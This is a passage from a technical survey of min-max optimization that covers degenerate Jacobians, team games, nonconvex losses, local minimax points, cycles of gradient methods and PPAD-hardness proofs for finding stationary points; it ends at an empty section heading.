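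In hidden matching pennies, taking ten gradient steps per regression led to faster convergence than the preconditioned method. Taking a hundred steps fitted the targets better but slowed convergence per round. The same pattern appeared in rock-paper-scissors. D'Orazio and colleagues also applied the method to a VI that does not come from a game, predicting future rewards for two simulated robots. Averaged over 20 runs, it reached lower errors than the standard method, and in less time.

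### Unreachable strategies and degenerate Jacobians

If the map cannot reach every strategy, the players may converge to the equilibrium of a different game, or there may be no equilibrium at all. Suppose that in matching pennies, the player who wants the coins to match uses a network that can only output a probability of heads of 0.6 or more. The opponent then always plays tails, so the player's best option is 0.6, which loses 0.2 per round on average instead of breaking even.

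The circle game from Hajek's notes, which has no equilibrium, is a more serious failure. For points x and y on the unit circle, the squared distance is 2 − 2x·y, so the game is bilinear in the points. If both players could choose any point in the disc, with the same bilinear payoff, it would be an equilibrium for both to choose the centre. But a map parameterized by a single angle reaches only the circle itself, which is not convex.

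A degenerate Jacobian can create false solutions even when every strategy is reachable. The bluffing game is a hidden bilinear game with the map (c, d) → (c, cd), whose Jacobian has determinant c. At c = 0, player 2 cannot change s and t independently by a small move, which is why the VI has a solution there that is not an equilibrium.

A nearly degenerate Jacobian also causes trouble. With p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), or about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Suppose a matching pennies player at this point faces an opponent who always plays tails. With a step size of 0.01, the preconditioned method's target is p = 0.979. But the method divides the desired change in p by the derivative, which lowers θ by about 20 and takes p almost to zero. A regression would search for the θ that gives p = 0.979.

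This problem affects the theorems as well as the numerical behaviour. D'Orazio and colleagues prove that the assumptions behind the discrete-time results of Sakos and colleagues cannot all hold at once. If the map is smooth and its singular values stay between two positive constants everywhere, its outputs must be unbounded, but the proofs also assume a bounded strategy set. In one dimension, for example, a function whose slope stays above a positive constant eventually exceeds any limit. The standard softmax map, which turns numbers into probabilities, violates the lower bound on the singular values. The argument of Sakos and colleagues may still apply to runs that stay where the singular values are within such bounds, but this needs a separate proof.

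Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove convergence to an equilibrium for networks with one very wide hidden layer. The game must have a saddle point and be strongly convex-concave in the networks' outputs, with a bilinear interaction. The players take turns making gradient steps. With high probability, random initial weights give a Jacobian whose smallest singular value is well above zero, and it stays that way within some radius of the starting point. The proof bounds the total distance the weights travel and shows that they never leave this region, so the players converge geometrically.

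The required width is of order n³/d for n training examples with d inputs each, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on strong convexity. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, that is about ten million hidden units. Comparable results for ordinary minimisation need a width of order n. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that their conditions also make the initial networks mildly close to equilibrium. The theorem does not cover the fixed-width deep networks common in practice.

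## Counterexamples: three players, teams and nonconvex losses

In a two-player zero-sum game with a convex-concave payoff, the value does not depend on who moves first, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, and the players can find an equilibrium efficiently. These guarantees can fail if the game has a third player, if one side is a team whose members choose independently, or if a player's loss is not convex. A small game can show what goes wrong in each case.

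### A passive third player

Adding a player who does nothing makes any two-player game zero-sum. Let f₁ and f₂ be arbitrary losses, and give player 3 a single strategy and the loss f₃ = −f₁ − f₂. The losses then sum to zero in every outcome, and the equilibria do not change because players 1 and 2 have the same strategies and losses as before. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this device in 1944 to bring general games into the zero-sum theory. An algorithm that finds equilibria in three-player zero-sum games would therefore also find them in every two-player game, which is a PPAD-complete problem.

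In the coordination game, for example, the third player pays 2 when the coins match and receives 2 when they differ. The game still has three isolated equilibria. The third player loses 2 at two of them and breaks even at the other, so the game has no single value.

The Jacobian shows where the two-player proof breaks down. The block of its symmetric part that links players i and j is half the mixed second derivative of fᵢ + fⱼ. With two players this sum is zero. With more players, it equals minus the sum of everyone else's losses, so the block is

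Sᵢⱼ = −½ ∇ᵢ∇ⱼ(sum of fₖ over all players k other than i and j).

The block vanishes if no other player's loss contains an interaction between i and j. In the coordination game, f₃ = 2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) is such an interaction, and S₁₂ = −4. The interaction also violates the condition of Jelassi and colleagues. The total loss in this game is zero and therefore convex, but f₃ is not concave in p and q together.

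### Pairwise zero-sum games

In a polymatrix game, each player is a node of a graph and each edge is a finite two-player game. Each player uses one mixed strategy in all of their games, and their loss is the sum of the losses from those games. *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2020) calls such a game zero-sum if the players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome. No player's loss contains an interaction between two other players, so in a zero-sum game the blocks Sᵢⱼ have no effect on changes that keep each player's probabilities summing to one. The diagonal blocks are zero because each loss is linear in the player's own strategy. F is therefore monotone for any number of players.

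The definition allows the payoffs on an edge to have a nonzero sum, as long as other edges compensate. *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games* (2022) relies on a result of Yang Cai and coauthors that one can always rewrite the edges so that each pair's payoffs have a constant sum, without changing any player's total payoff. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019) requires the matrix of all the pairwise games to be antisymmetric, which makes every edge zero-sum.

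Linear programming also finds an equilibrium. Choose mixed strategies x and numbers wᵢ to minimise the sum of the wᵢ, subject to

−fᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) ≤ wᵢ for every player i and every pure strategy s of that player.

These constraints are linear because each player's payoff is a sum over opponents. The players' payoffs at any x add up to zero, so the smallest possible sum of the wᵢ at that x is the total of what each player could gain by deviating alone. This total is zero exactly when x is an equilibrium.

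Two of the minimax guarantees are still lost. Suppose three players show coins, and let rᵢ be player i's probability of heads minus the probability of tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to match player 1. Each also wants to differ from the player who is trying to match them. Then

F(r) = (r₃ − r₂, r₁ − r₃, r₂ − r₁),

and the equilibria are the profiles with r₁ = r₂ = r₃. They form a convex set, as monotonicity requires, but they are not interchangeable. If player 1 always shows heads and the others always show tails, each is following some equilibrium, yet player 3 would gain by switching to heads.

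The value can also be ambiguous. Suppose player 2 decides whether player 1 pays player 3 one unit or the reverse, and the money passes through player 2. Both pairwise games are zero-sum, and player 2's net loss is zero either way. Every profile is therefore an equilibrium, and player 1's equilibrium loss can be anything from −1 to 1.

### Teams that cannot coordinate

Two teammates and an opponent each choose left or right. The team scores 1 if both teammates choose the side that the opponent did not, and 0 otherwise. If the teammates choose left with probabilities a and b, and the opponent does so with probability c, the expected score is

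u = c(1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − c)ab.

An opponent who knows a and b can limit the score to the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). The product of these two numbers is a(1 − a)·b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The team achieves 1/4 when both members toss fair coins.

If the opponent commits first, both teammates can pick the side the opponent uses less, which scores at least 1/2. The opponent's best commitment is a fair coin, which limits the score to exactly 1/2. The max-min value is therefore 1/4 and the min-max value is 1/2, even though each of the three players' losses is linear in that player's own strategy.

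The minimax theorem does not apply because the team's score is not jointly concave in (a, b). Against an opponent who flips a fair coin, the team scores 1/2 with a = b = 0 and with a = b = 1, but only 1/4 at the midpoint. In the two-round bluffing game, a change of variables fixed the same problem because the player remembered the first move. Here, the teammates would need to share a coin to fix it. If they both go left on heads and both go right on tails, they score 1/2 against any opponent.

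Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, identify this lack of convexity as the main difficulty with teams, and cite bridge as a game where partners cannot freely communicate. They credit Leonard Schulman and Umesh Vazirani with analysing how the gap between the two values depends on the number of players. In the example, k teammates who all have to pick the right side can guarantee 1/2 with a shared coin but only 2⁻ᵏ without one, which is less than 0.001 for ten teammates.

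As a three-player game, the example has three Nash equilibria: all three players toss fair coins, all choose left, or all choose right. The team scores 1/4 in the first and 0 in the other two, where neither teammate can improve the score by changing strategy alone. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the term "team-maxmin equilibrium" in 1997 for the equilibrium that is best for the team.

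Gradient play leads away from that equilibrium. In continuous time,

a′ = b − c, b′ = a − c and c′ = a + b − 1.

Near the centre, any difference between a and b decays, while their common deviation from ½ and that of c spiral outward. Unless the players start with exactly a + b = 1 and c = ½, they reach the boundary of the cube and all end up on the same side, where the team scores nothing. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, Fivos Kalogiannis and coauthors proved in 2023 that certain natural learning algorithms also fail to converge with two players on each side. Finding an equilibrium of such games is PPAD-complete.

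### A nonconvex loss

Even with one player on each side, an equilibrium may not exist if the maximiser's payoff is not concave. Daskalakis gives the example f(x, y) = (x − y)² in *How to train deep neural nets to be strategic*. As noted earlier, this game has no equilibrium. If both strategies are in [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1], the minimiser chooses x = ½ and loses 1/4 when moving first, but loses nothing when moving second.

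The operator is F(x, y) = 2(x − y)·(1, 1), and the symmetric part of its Jacobian is diagonal with entries 2 and −2. The negative entry comes entirely from the maximiser's own curvature. As before, every point with x = y solves the VI. No other point does, because gradient steps move both players towards 0 when x > y and towards 1 when x < y.

Suppose the players take gradient steps of size η = ¼ from (0.7, 0.3). Both gradients have the same size, so the minimiser moves down towards y while the maximiser moves down just as fast to get away. The next profile is (0.5, 0.1). After another step the maximiser is stuck at 0 and the minimiser is at 0.3, and from then on x halves at each step:

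(0.7, 0.3) → (0.5, 0.1) → (0.3, 0) → (0.15, 0) → (0.075, 0) → …

The limit is (0, 0), where the maximiser earns 0 but could earn 1 by switching to y = 1. This makes y = 0 the worst response to x = 0. The duality gap at any profile is the larger of x² and (1 − x)², so the gap at (0, 0) is 1, its maximum. If y starts above x, play converges to (1, 1) instead, where the gap is also 1.

The methods that stopped cycling do not help here. Inside the square, extragradient's trial step changes x and y by the same amount, so F is the same at the trial point as at the starting point, and the update is an ordinary gradient step. At the boundary, the trial step only slows the approach to the corner. Averaging does not help either, because the running averages of a convergent sequence converge to the same limit. The maximiser's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, since always playing 1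 would have earned nearly 1 per round. The regret bound for gradient steps relied on the tangent inequality for concave payoffs, which does not hold here.

### Local solution concepts

Since an equilibrium may not exist, one might look instead for a local Nash equilibrium, a profile where neither player can gain by moving a short distance alone. Any such profile in the interior must satisfy f_xx ≥ 0 and f_yy ≤ 0. The game (x − y)² has no local Nash equilibrium, because the minimiser can gain by moving towards y unless x = y, and wherever x = y the maximiser is at a minimum.

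Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this concept suits players who move simultaneously, whereas many problems in machine learning have an order. For example, a designer picks a classifier, and an attacker then looks for inputs that fool it. A global minimax point is a pair (x*, y*) in which x* minimises the worst case, max over y of f(x, y), and y* is a best reply to x*. Their local version, a local minimax point, requires that

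- y* is a local maximum of f(x*, y) as a function of y, and
- for every small enough ε, x* is a local minimum of the function gε(x) = max of f(x, y) over all y within ε of y*.

The maximiser may therefore adjust after seeing the minimiser's move, but only slightly. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point. The converse fails for f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin. With y fixed at 0, the minimiser would gain by moving. But the maximiser's best reply to x is y = 2.5x, after which the loss is 5.25x², and that is smallest at x = 0. More generally, if f_yy < 0, the test for the minimiser replaces f_xx ≥ 0 with

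f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy ≥ 0,

where the additional term measures how much the maximiser gains by replying.

In the game (x − y)², the only local maxima in y are at the ends of the interval. If y* = 1 and x* is below 1, then for small ε, gε(x) = (1 − x)² near x*, which the minimiser can lower by increasing x. By the same argument, y* cannot be 0, so the game has no local minimax point. Jin and colleagues use a similar function, y² − 2xy, which is (x − y)² minus x², to prove that such points need not exist.

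The global minimax points are (½, 0) and (½, 1), and neither is stationary. At (½, 1), the minimiser's gradient points towards 1, but once x passes ½ the best reply jumps to 0. A method that follows only local gradients cannot detect this jump. If the method is given the maximiser's best reply at every step, x falls when it is above ½, where the reply is 0, and rises when it is below ½, where the reply is 1. With small steps, x therefore stays close to ½. Jin and colleagues prove a general convergence bound for this method, but finding a global best reply to a nonconcave payoff can be NP-hard.

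Randomising also restores an equilibrium. The minimiser plays ½, and the maximiser plays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected loss from any x is ¼ + (x − ½)², so the minimiser's best choice is ½ and the value of the game is ¼. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that mixed equilibria exist for all continuous losses on closed and bounded sets. The maximiser mixes only two strategies in this game, but Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues note in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* that a mixed equilibrium can need infinitely many.

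The table shows which points satisfy each concept in this game, and whether a solution exists for every smooth f when both strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex.

| Concept | Solutions for (x − y)² on [0, 1]² | Always exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none | no |
| Local Nash equilibrium | none | no |
| Local minimax point | none | no |
| Global minimax point | (½, 0) and (½, 1) | yes |
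| Mixed Nash equilibrium | x = ½, y = 0 or 1 with equal probability | yes |
| First-order stationary point | every point with x = y | yes |

These distinctions largely disappear in convex-concave games. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) proves that, for an interior point of such a game, being local minimax, being stationary and being a saddle point are equivalent. Without convex-concave structure, first-order stationarity is the only concept in the table that some point always satisfies and that can be checked from the players' gradients. In this game, the stationary points include the corner (0, 0).

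### Cycles that contain no stationary point

Gradient methods may not even find a stationary point. On f = xy, the cycles of gradient play are fragile, and extragradient's small correction is enough to turn them into convergence. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that a slight change to the game can produce a cycle that attracts all these methods. Their example is

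f(x, y) = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴)

on the whole plane, with a small ε > 0. In continuous time, gradient play follows x′ = −y and y′ = x + ε(y − y³), and the only stationary point is the origin. The squared distance r² from the origin changes at the rate

2xx′ + 2yy′ = 2ε(y² − y⁴).

For small ε, the players go almost exactly around a circle in each turn. On a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and that of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8, so the average rate is

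ε(r² − ¾r⁴).

This is positive for r² < 4/3 and negative for r² > 4/3. Play that starts near the origin moves outwards, play that starts further out moves inwards, and both approach a cycle of radius about 1.15. The cause is again the maximiser's curvature, since the payoff is not concave in y where |y| is below about 0.58. The violation of concavity is at most ε.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that if such an attracting cycle exists, players who start near it and take small enough, suitably shrinking steps converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even with noisy gradients. The theorem covers gradient steps, the proximal point method, extragradient and optimistic gradient, as well as versions in which the players take turns. A gradient step has length of order η, while extragradient's correction to it is of order η², so as η shrinks, the correction becomes too small to counteract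 the cycle's attraction. On f = xy there is no such attraction, so the same correction determines whether the players converge. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that bilinear games may be a poor test of methods meant for training neural networks.

Long steps can escape this particular cycle. Since

F(z)·z = −ε(y² − y⁴) ≥ −ε‖F(z)‖²,

the origin satisfies the weak Minty condition with ρ = ε. EG+, which keeps its trial step long, therefore converges to the origin if ε is small enough for the region where the players start. In simulations by Hsieh and colleagues with ε = 0.1, extragradient with a constant step of 0.01 stayed near the cycle, which fits this explanation because the step was much shorter than ε. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step sizes, did reach the origin. But at the origin the maximiser is at a local minimum of its payoff and could gain ε/4 by moving to y = 1 or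 y = −1.

Their other example has a stationary point that attracts nearby play but is hard to reach from further away:

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = ¼z² − ½z⁴ + ⅙z⁶.

The only stationary point is near (0.08, 0.41). Gradient play everywhere crosses the circle x² + y² = 1.3 outwards and the circle x² + y² = 4 inwards, so play that enters the ring between them never leaves. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a trapped path in the plane that meets no stationary point must approach a cycle. The appendix uses 4/3 and 2 instead of 1.3 and 4, but play moves outwards at (1, 1), which is on its outer circle, so it can leave that ring. A repelling cycle inside the inner circle separates the stationary point from the rest of the plane. In simulations, Adam and several methods that use second derivatives also failed to reach the point from outside, and the time average of a cycling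 run settled at a nonstationary point.

Hsieh and colleagues describe the shielded point as a desirable solution, but it is neither a local Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point, because f_yy is about +0.37 there, which puts the maximiser at a local minimum. The point attracts gradient play only because the minimiser's curvature, about 0.46, outweighs the maximiser's. Jin and colleagues show that as the maximiser's step size grows relative to the minimiser's, the stable limits of gradient play become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. This result does not guarantee convergence, and some functions, such as (x − y)², have no local minimax point.

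Daskalakis describes a method from 2023 that uses second derivatives and always converges to a first-order stationary point, though not necessarily in polynomial time. When Hsieh and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether cycles like these are why large neural networks are hard to train against each other.

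## Hardness proofs for min-max problems without convex-concave structure

If the payoff f of a zero-sum game is neither convex in x nor concave in y, first-order stationary points still exist. But no efficient algorithm can find even an approximate one in every such game, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. The first proof, in 2021, applied only to games with constraints that tie the players' choices together. Proofs from 2026 cover independent constraints, quadratic losses and teams of two.

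### How the cost depends on the precision

Suppose both players choose from the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, and f and its gradient change at a rate of at most 1. An ε-approximate first-order stationary point is a profile (x, y) where no feasible move improves either player's result by more than ε to first order:

∇ₓf(x, y)·(x' − x) ≥ −ε and ∇ᵧf(x, y)·(y' − y) ≤ ε for all x' and y'.

*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the difficulty of finding one depends on the shape of f.

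| Shape of f | Cost of an ε-approximate stationary point |
|---|---|
| Convex-concave | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Nonconvex-concave, or convex-nonconcave | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave | no algorithm polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless PPAD = P |

In the convex-concave case, each further correct digit adds a fixed amount of work, as with the ellipsoid algorithm for the Minty condition.

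To explain the middle row, we start with a single player who minimises a nonconvex function g with values between 0 and 1, without constraints. A gradient step of size 1 lowers g by at least ½‖∇g‖². Since g cannot fall by more than 1, at most 2/ε² steps can start from points where the gradient is longer than ε. However, no efficient method can even get close to the global minimum value in general.

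The same idea works if a second player has a concave payoff, since this maximiser's best reply to each x is then easy to compute. Subtracting a small penalty ½μ‖y‖² from f makes the best reply y*(x) unique and ensures that it changes gradually with x. The function Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y) then has the gradient ∇ₓf(x, y*(x)), and gradient steps in x lower Φ until they reach a stationary point. A penalty weight μ of order ε/d is small enough to keep the error below ε, and the number of steps stays polynomial in d and 1/ε. Since f need not depend on y, this case includes nonconvex minimisation, where every algorithm needs polynomially many queries in 1/ε in the worst case.

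With the roles exchanged, the argument covers convex-nonconcave games such as (x − y)² on the unit square.

If f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, computing Φ means maximising a nonconcave function, which can be NP-hard. The value of f does not measure progress either, because the minimiser lowers it while the maximiser raises it.

### Query complexity and the class CLS

An algorithm can be given access to f in two ways. In the black-box model, it can only query the values of f and ∇f at points it chooses. The query complexity of a problem is the number of queries the best algorithm needs in the worst case, even with unlimited computation between queries. Lower bounds on query complexity can be proved without unproved assumptions. In the white-box model, the algorithm receives a circuit or program that computes f and ∇f, and the relevant measure is the algorithm's running time. PPAD-hardness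 is a white-box result, and it rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if PPAD ≠ P, which is believed but unproved.

Neither kind of result implies the other. A fast algorithm that uses the program for f could still exist despite a query lower bound, and PPAD-hardness does not rule out a slow algorithm that makes few queries.

The easier cases of the problem involve CLS (continuous local search), a smaller class than PPAD. *The complexity of gradient descent*, a 2021 paper by John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani, proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. PLS is the class of local search problems, where a solution exists because a search that improves some objective at every step must eventually stop. In a typical CLS problem, the input is a continuous function p and a continuous map g that is supposed to lower p, and the task is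 to find a point x where g lowers p by no more than ε.

*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) uses a discrete version, the end-of-line problem with a whole number attached to every node. The numbers increase along every line. The task is again to find another end of a line, but the solver can now use the numbers as an additional clue.

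Minimising a smooth function by gradient descent, where the function's value measures progress, is CLS-complete if ε is exponentially small. When ε is one over a polynomial in d, the 1/ε² bound on the number of steps makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but min-max problems are already PPAD-hard at this precision. Researchers believe that PPAD is strictly larger than CLS, so CLS-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than PPAD-hardness.

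### Constraints that couple the players

Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis published the first hardness proof for this problem in 2021. They showed that finding an approximate stationary point is in PPAD, and that it is PPAD-hard if the constraints are coupled, meaning that one player's choice can limit the other's. They also proved that every algorithm for the coupled case needs a number of queries exponential in d or in 1/ε.

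Their proof, and the simpler ones that followed, turn a VI into a min-max problem with the function

f(x, y) = F(x)·(x − y).

Its gradients are

∇ₓf = F(x) + J(x)ᵀ(x − y) and ∇ᵧf = −F(x),

where J is the Jacobian of F. The minimiser moves along −∇ₓf and the maximiser along ∇ᵧf. If x and y are close together, both directions are approximately −F(x). The players then move together, as if they were a single point following −F, and they can stop only near a solution of the VI. F can be any smooth operator here, including one that comes from a general-sum game.

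Without a constraint that keeps x close to y, the error term J(x)ᵀ(x − y) can create false solutions. Take F(x) = ½ − x on [0, 1], whose VI has the solutions 0, ½ and 1. The objective f(x, y) = (½ − x)(x − y) has stationary points at (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1), which correspond to these solutions, but also at (¼, 0) and (¾, 1). At (¾, 1), F is −¼ and the error term is +¼, so the minimiser's gradient is zero even though ¾ does not solve the VI. Requiring |x − y| ≤ 0.1 makes both false solutions infeasible, and x is then within 0.1 of a VI solution at every remaining stationary point.

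Since f is linear in y, it is concave in y. With independent constraints, the problem is therefore nonconvex-concave, and algorithms polynomial in d and 1/ε exist for it. Bernasconi and colleagues conclude that the hardness proved in 2021 comes from the coupled constraints. Most applications have no such coupling. For example, when two neural networks train against each other, the weights of one do not restrict the weights of the other.

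### Two hard problems inside one game

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even if each player chooses from a cube, unrestricted by the other's choice. The result holds when 1/ε and the bounds on f, its gradient and its smoothness are all polynomial in d. Since a 2021 proof had already shown that the problem is in PPAD, it is PPAD-complete.

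Hardness proofs for general-sum games often have one player imitate the other. The imitator wants y close to x, and the other player wants x close to F(y), so together they find a fixed point of F. Imitation fails in a zero-sum game because whenever one player gains from being close, the other gains from moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore let the players separate and encode information in the distance between them. Their construction combines two PPAD-complete problems.

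One is a linear VI. The input is an m × m matrix D and a vector c, with all entries between −1 and 1. The task is to find a z in [0, 1]ᵐ such that, for every coordinate j and every z'ⱼ in [0, 1],

(Dz + c)ⱼ(z'ⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ −ρ.

This is PPAD-complete for some constant ρ > 0, so the linear VI is hard even if the permitted error does not shrink as m grows.

The other problem is Pure-Circuit, which Argyrios Deligkas and coauthors introduced in 2022. It concerns a circuit that has two kinds of gates and may contain loops. Every node takes the value 0, 1 or "undecided".

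- A NOR gate has two inputs. Its output must be 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if at least one input is 1. In all other cases the output is free.
- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it. If the input is undecided, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

The task is to find values that satisfy every gate. Suppose a NOR gate has inputs u and v and output w, and a PURIFY gate has input w and outputs u and v. If w were 1, then u and v would be 1, so w would have to be 0. If w were 0, then u and v would be 0, so w would have to be 1. In every solution, therefore, w is undecided, one of u and v is 0, and the other is undecided. Small loops like this one are easy to solve by hand, but large circuits can encode any end-of-line problem.

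### The game and its error term

In the game, each node of the circuit has a block of variables x for the minimiser and a matching block y for the maximiser. The node's value is 0 if ‖x − y‖² is at most 3m, 1 if it is at least 3m + 1, and undecided in between. For each gate, a smooth function of the distances at its inputs gives a signal s between 0 and 1, which is the value the output node should have.

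The signal s switches a copy of the linear VI on or off at the output node through the term s(Dx + c)·(x − y) in f. Ideally, the players would come together at that node when s = 0 and separate when s = 1.

However, x and y also affect the gates that the node feeds into. When a player changes the distance at one node, the signals at later nodes change, which changes the weight of the VI terms there. This adds 2Δ(x − y) to the minimiser's gradient and subtracts the same amount from the maximiser's, where Δ depends on the state of the later nodes. If Δ is large, this effect can outweigh the term that should make the players separate.

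Bernasconi and Castiglioni deal with this by guessing Δ. They give each node n copies of its variables, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and add Mᵢ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² to f for each copy. The weights Mᵢ are evenly spaced, at a small distance δ, from about −δn/2 to δn/2. With the signs arranged so that x minimises, the gradients for copy i are

∇f in xᵢ = s(Dxᵢ + c + Dᵀ(xᵢ − yᵢ)) + 2(Mᵢ + Δ)(xᵢ − yᵢ),

∇f in yᵢ = −s(Dxᵢ + c) − 2(Mᵢ + Δ)(xᵢ − yᵢ).

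If Mᵢ is close to −Δ, the guess is right and the error nearly cancels. In the other copies, the last term dominates. It pushes both players the same way, since one of them minimises and the other maximises. If it pushes both down in some coordinate, the player with the larger value can still move down to the other's value. So neither can be at rest unless their values are nearly equal, with a gap of at most about 3m/|Mᵢ + Δ| in each coordinate.

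It remains to show that one of the guesses is always close. Since the weights are evenly spaced, the bounds on the gaps shrink like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … as the guesses get worse, so their sum grows only like log n, where n is the number of copies. The VI terms at a node are at most proportional to the sum of its gaps, and Δ comes from the VI terms at later nodes, so Δ also grows at most like log n. The range of the guesses grows like n, which is faster than the bound on Δ, so some polynomial number of copies is enough.

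### The dichotomy

At a stationary point, there are two cases for each node whose signal is definite.

If s = 0, the VI term is off, and xᵢ and yᵢ nearly coincide in every copy except at most two, where |Mᵢ + Δ| is below δ. Each exception adds at most m to the squared distance, so the total stays below 3m and the node correctly has the value 0.

If s = 1, at least 1/δ copies have |Mᵢ + Δ| ≤ 1. If the gaps between xᵢ and yᵢ in one of these copies add up to less than ρ/10, the error terms are small enough for xᵢ to solve the linear VI. If no xᵢ solves it, each of these copies therefore adds at least ρ²/(100m) to the squared distance. Bernasconi and Castiglioni set δ = ρ²/(1024m²), which makes the total more than 10m. This is above 3m + 1, so the node has the value 1.

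At every stationary point, therefore, either some copy xᵢ solves the linear VI or the distances satisfy every gate of the circuit. An algorithm can test each xᵢ and, if none solves the VI, read off the node values. Both embedded problems encode the same end-of-line instance, so either outcome yields a solution to it.

The one-dimensional example needed coupled constraints to exclude the false solution (¾, 1), but this construction uses solutions of that kind to encode the value 1. It includes the linear VI because no gadget of this type can avoid solutions with x = y. The VI term is zero whenever x = y, so its gradients push both players in the same direction at such points, and by Brouwer's theorem there is a point with x = y where neither player moves. The construction makes these unavoidable solutions hard to find.

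Under the Minty condition, extragradient needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The theorem therefore also implies that, unless PPAD = P, some of these games have no Minty solution, so this guarantee does not cover them.

### Exponentially many queries

The February proof gives no lower bound on the number of queries. Given enough time, an algorithm that can see the whole circuit and the matrix D could solve both embedded problems without evaluating f. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues proved that any algorithm with black-box access must query f or ∇f a number of times exponential in d, even if ε is only inversely polynomial in d. "Exponential" here means at least 2^(k·d^c) for some constants k, c > 0.

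They added an oracle gate to Pure-Circuit to hide information from the algorithm. This gate applies an unknown function to a string of bits, and its output has to be correct only if every input is a definite 0 or 1. Finding values that satisfy a circuit with V nodes then takes at least 2^(cV^(1/3)) calls to the unknown function, for some constant c > 0. The bound comes from a 1989 result by Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis on the number of queries needed to find a Brouwer fixed point.

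The unknown function is defined only on bit strings, but f must be smooth. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore interpolate between the strings so that computing the value and gradient at any point takes at most one call to the unknown function. Queries to f then reveal little more than direct calls would. They also replace the linear VI, which contains no hidden information, with a smooth version of the Brouwer problem.

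This bound does not depend on any assumption about PPAD, and it holds however much an algorithm computes between queries. It therefore rules out algorithms that make few queries but need a long computation, like the one Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis found in 2024 for fixed points of contraction maps, which bring every two points closer together.

### Quadratic losses

The functions in these proofs are complicated, but two groups independently showed in June that the problem is hard even for quadratic polynomials. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved that finding an ε-approximate stationary point on the cube is PPAD-hard for quadratic f and inversely polynomial ε. The problem remains hard if f is multilinear, meaning that no variable multiplies itself, and each variable appears in at most three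 monomials. Anagnostides and colleagues proved PPAD-completeness for quadratic multilinear f at the same precision.

A quadratic function has the form

f(x, y) = x·Q₁x + x·Ay − y·Q₂y + b·x + c·y,

with symmetric matrices Q₁ and Q₂. As in every two-player zero-sum game, the interaction A does not affect monotonicity, so F is monotone exactly when Q₁ and Q₂ are positive semidefinite. In the multilinear case, both have zeros on the diagonal, and such a matrix is positive semidefinite only if it is zero. Apart from bilinear games, then, no multilinear quadratic game passes the monotonicity test.

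Both groups first build a hard function of degree three. In the February construction, the signals need smooth step functions, which are not polynomials of low degree. Bernasconi and colleagues replace them with extra variables for the minimiser. For a NOR gate with inputs u and v, they use terms such as

ū(3m − ‖xᵤ − yᵤ‖²) + v̄(3m − ‖xᵥ − yᵥ‖²) + τw(ū + v̄ − ½),

with a small τ > 0. The minimiser sets ū to 1 if the squared distance at u exceeds 3m and to 0 if it is smaller, and likewise for v̄. The term with weight τ is too small to change these choices. It makes the minimiser set w to 1 if ū and v̄ are both 0, and to 0 if either is 1, which is the NOR rule. A term of weight τ² then lets w switch on the linear VI at the output node.

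Going from degree three to degree two takes another idea, because a quadratic game with rational coefficients always has a stationary point with rational coordinates, while all stationary points of a cubic game can be irrational. No simple translation can therefore match exact solutions to exact solutions, so the proofs match approximate ones.

An algebraic identity reduces the task to cubes of single quantities:

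xyz = ⅙[(x + y + z)³ − (x + y)³ − (x + z)³ − (y + z)³ + x³ + y³ + z³].

Anagnostides and colleagues approximate each cube by the highest of many tangents. An extra player variable selects the tangent, and multiplying this variable by a tangent, which is linear, gives only a quadratic term. If the points of tangency are 0.1 apart and x = 0.52, the highest tangent is the one at 0.5, whose slope is 0.75, while the cube's slope is 0.81. A finer grid brings the slopes closer. Stationarity depends only on slopes, so any approximate stationary point of the quadratic game yields one of the cubic game.

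### Teams of two

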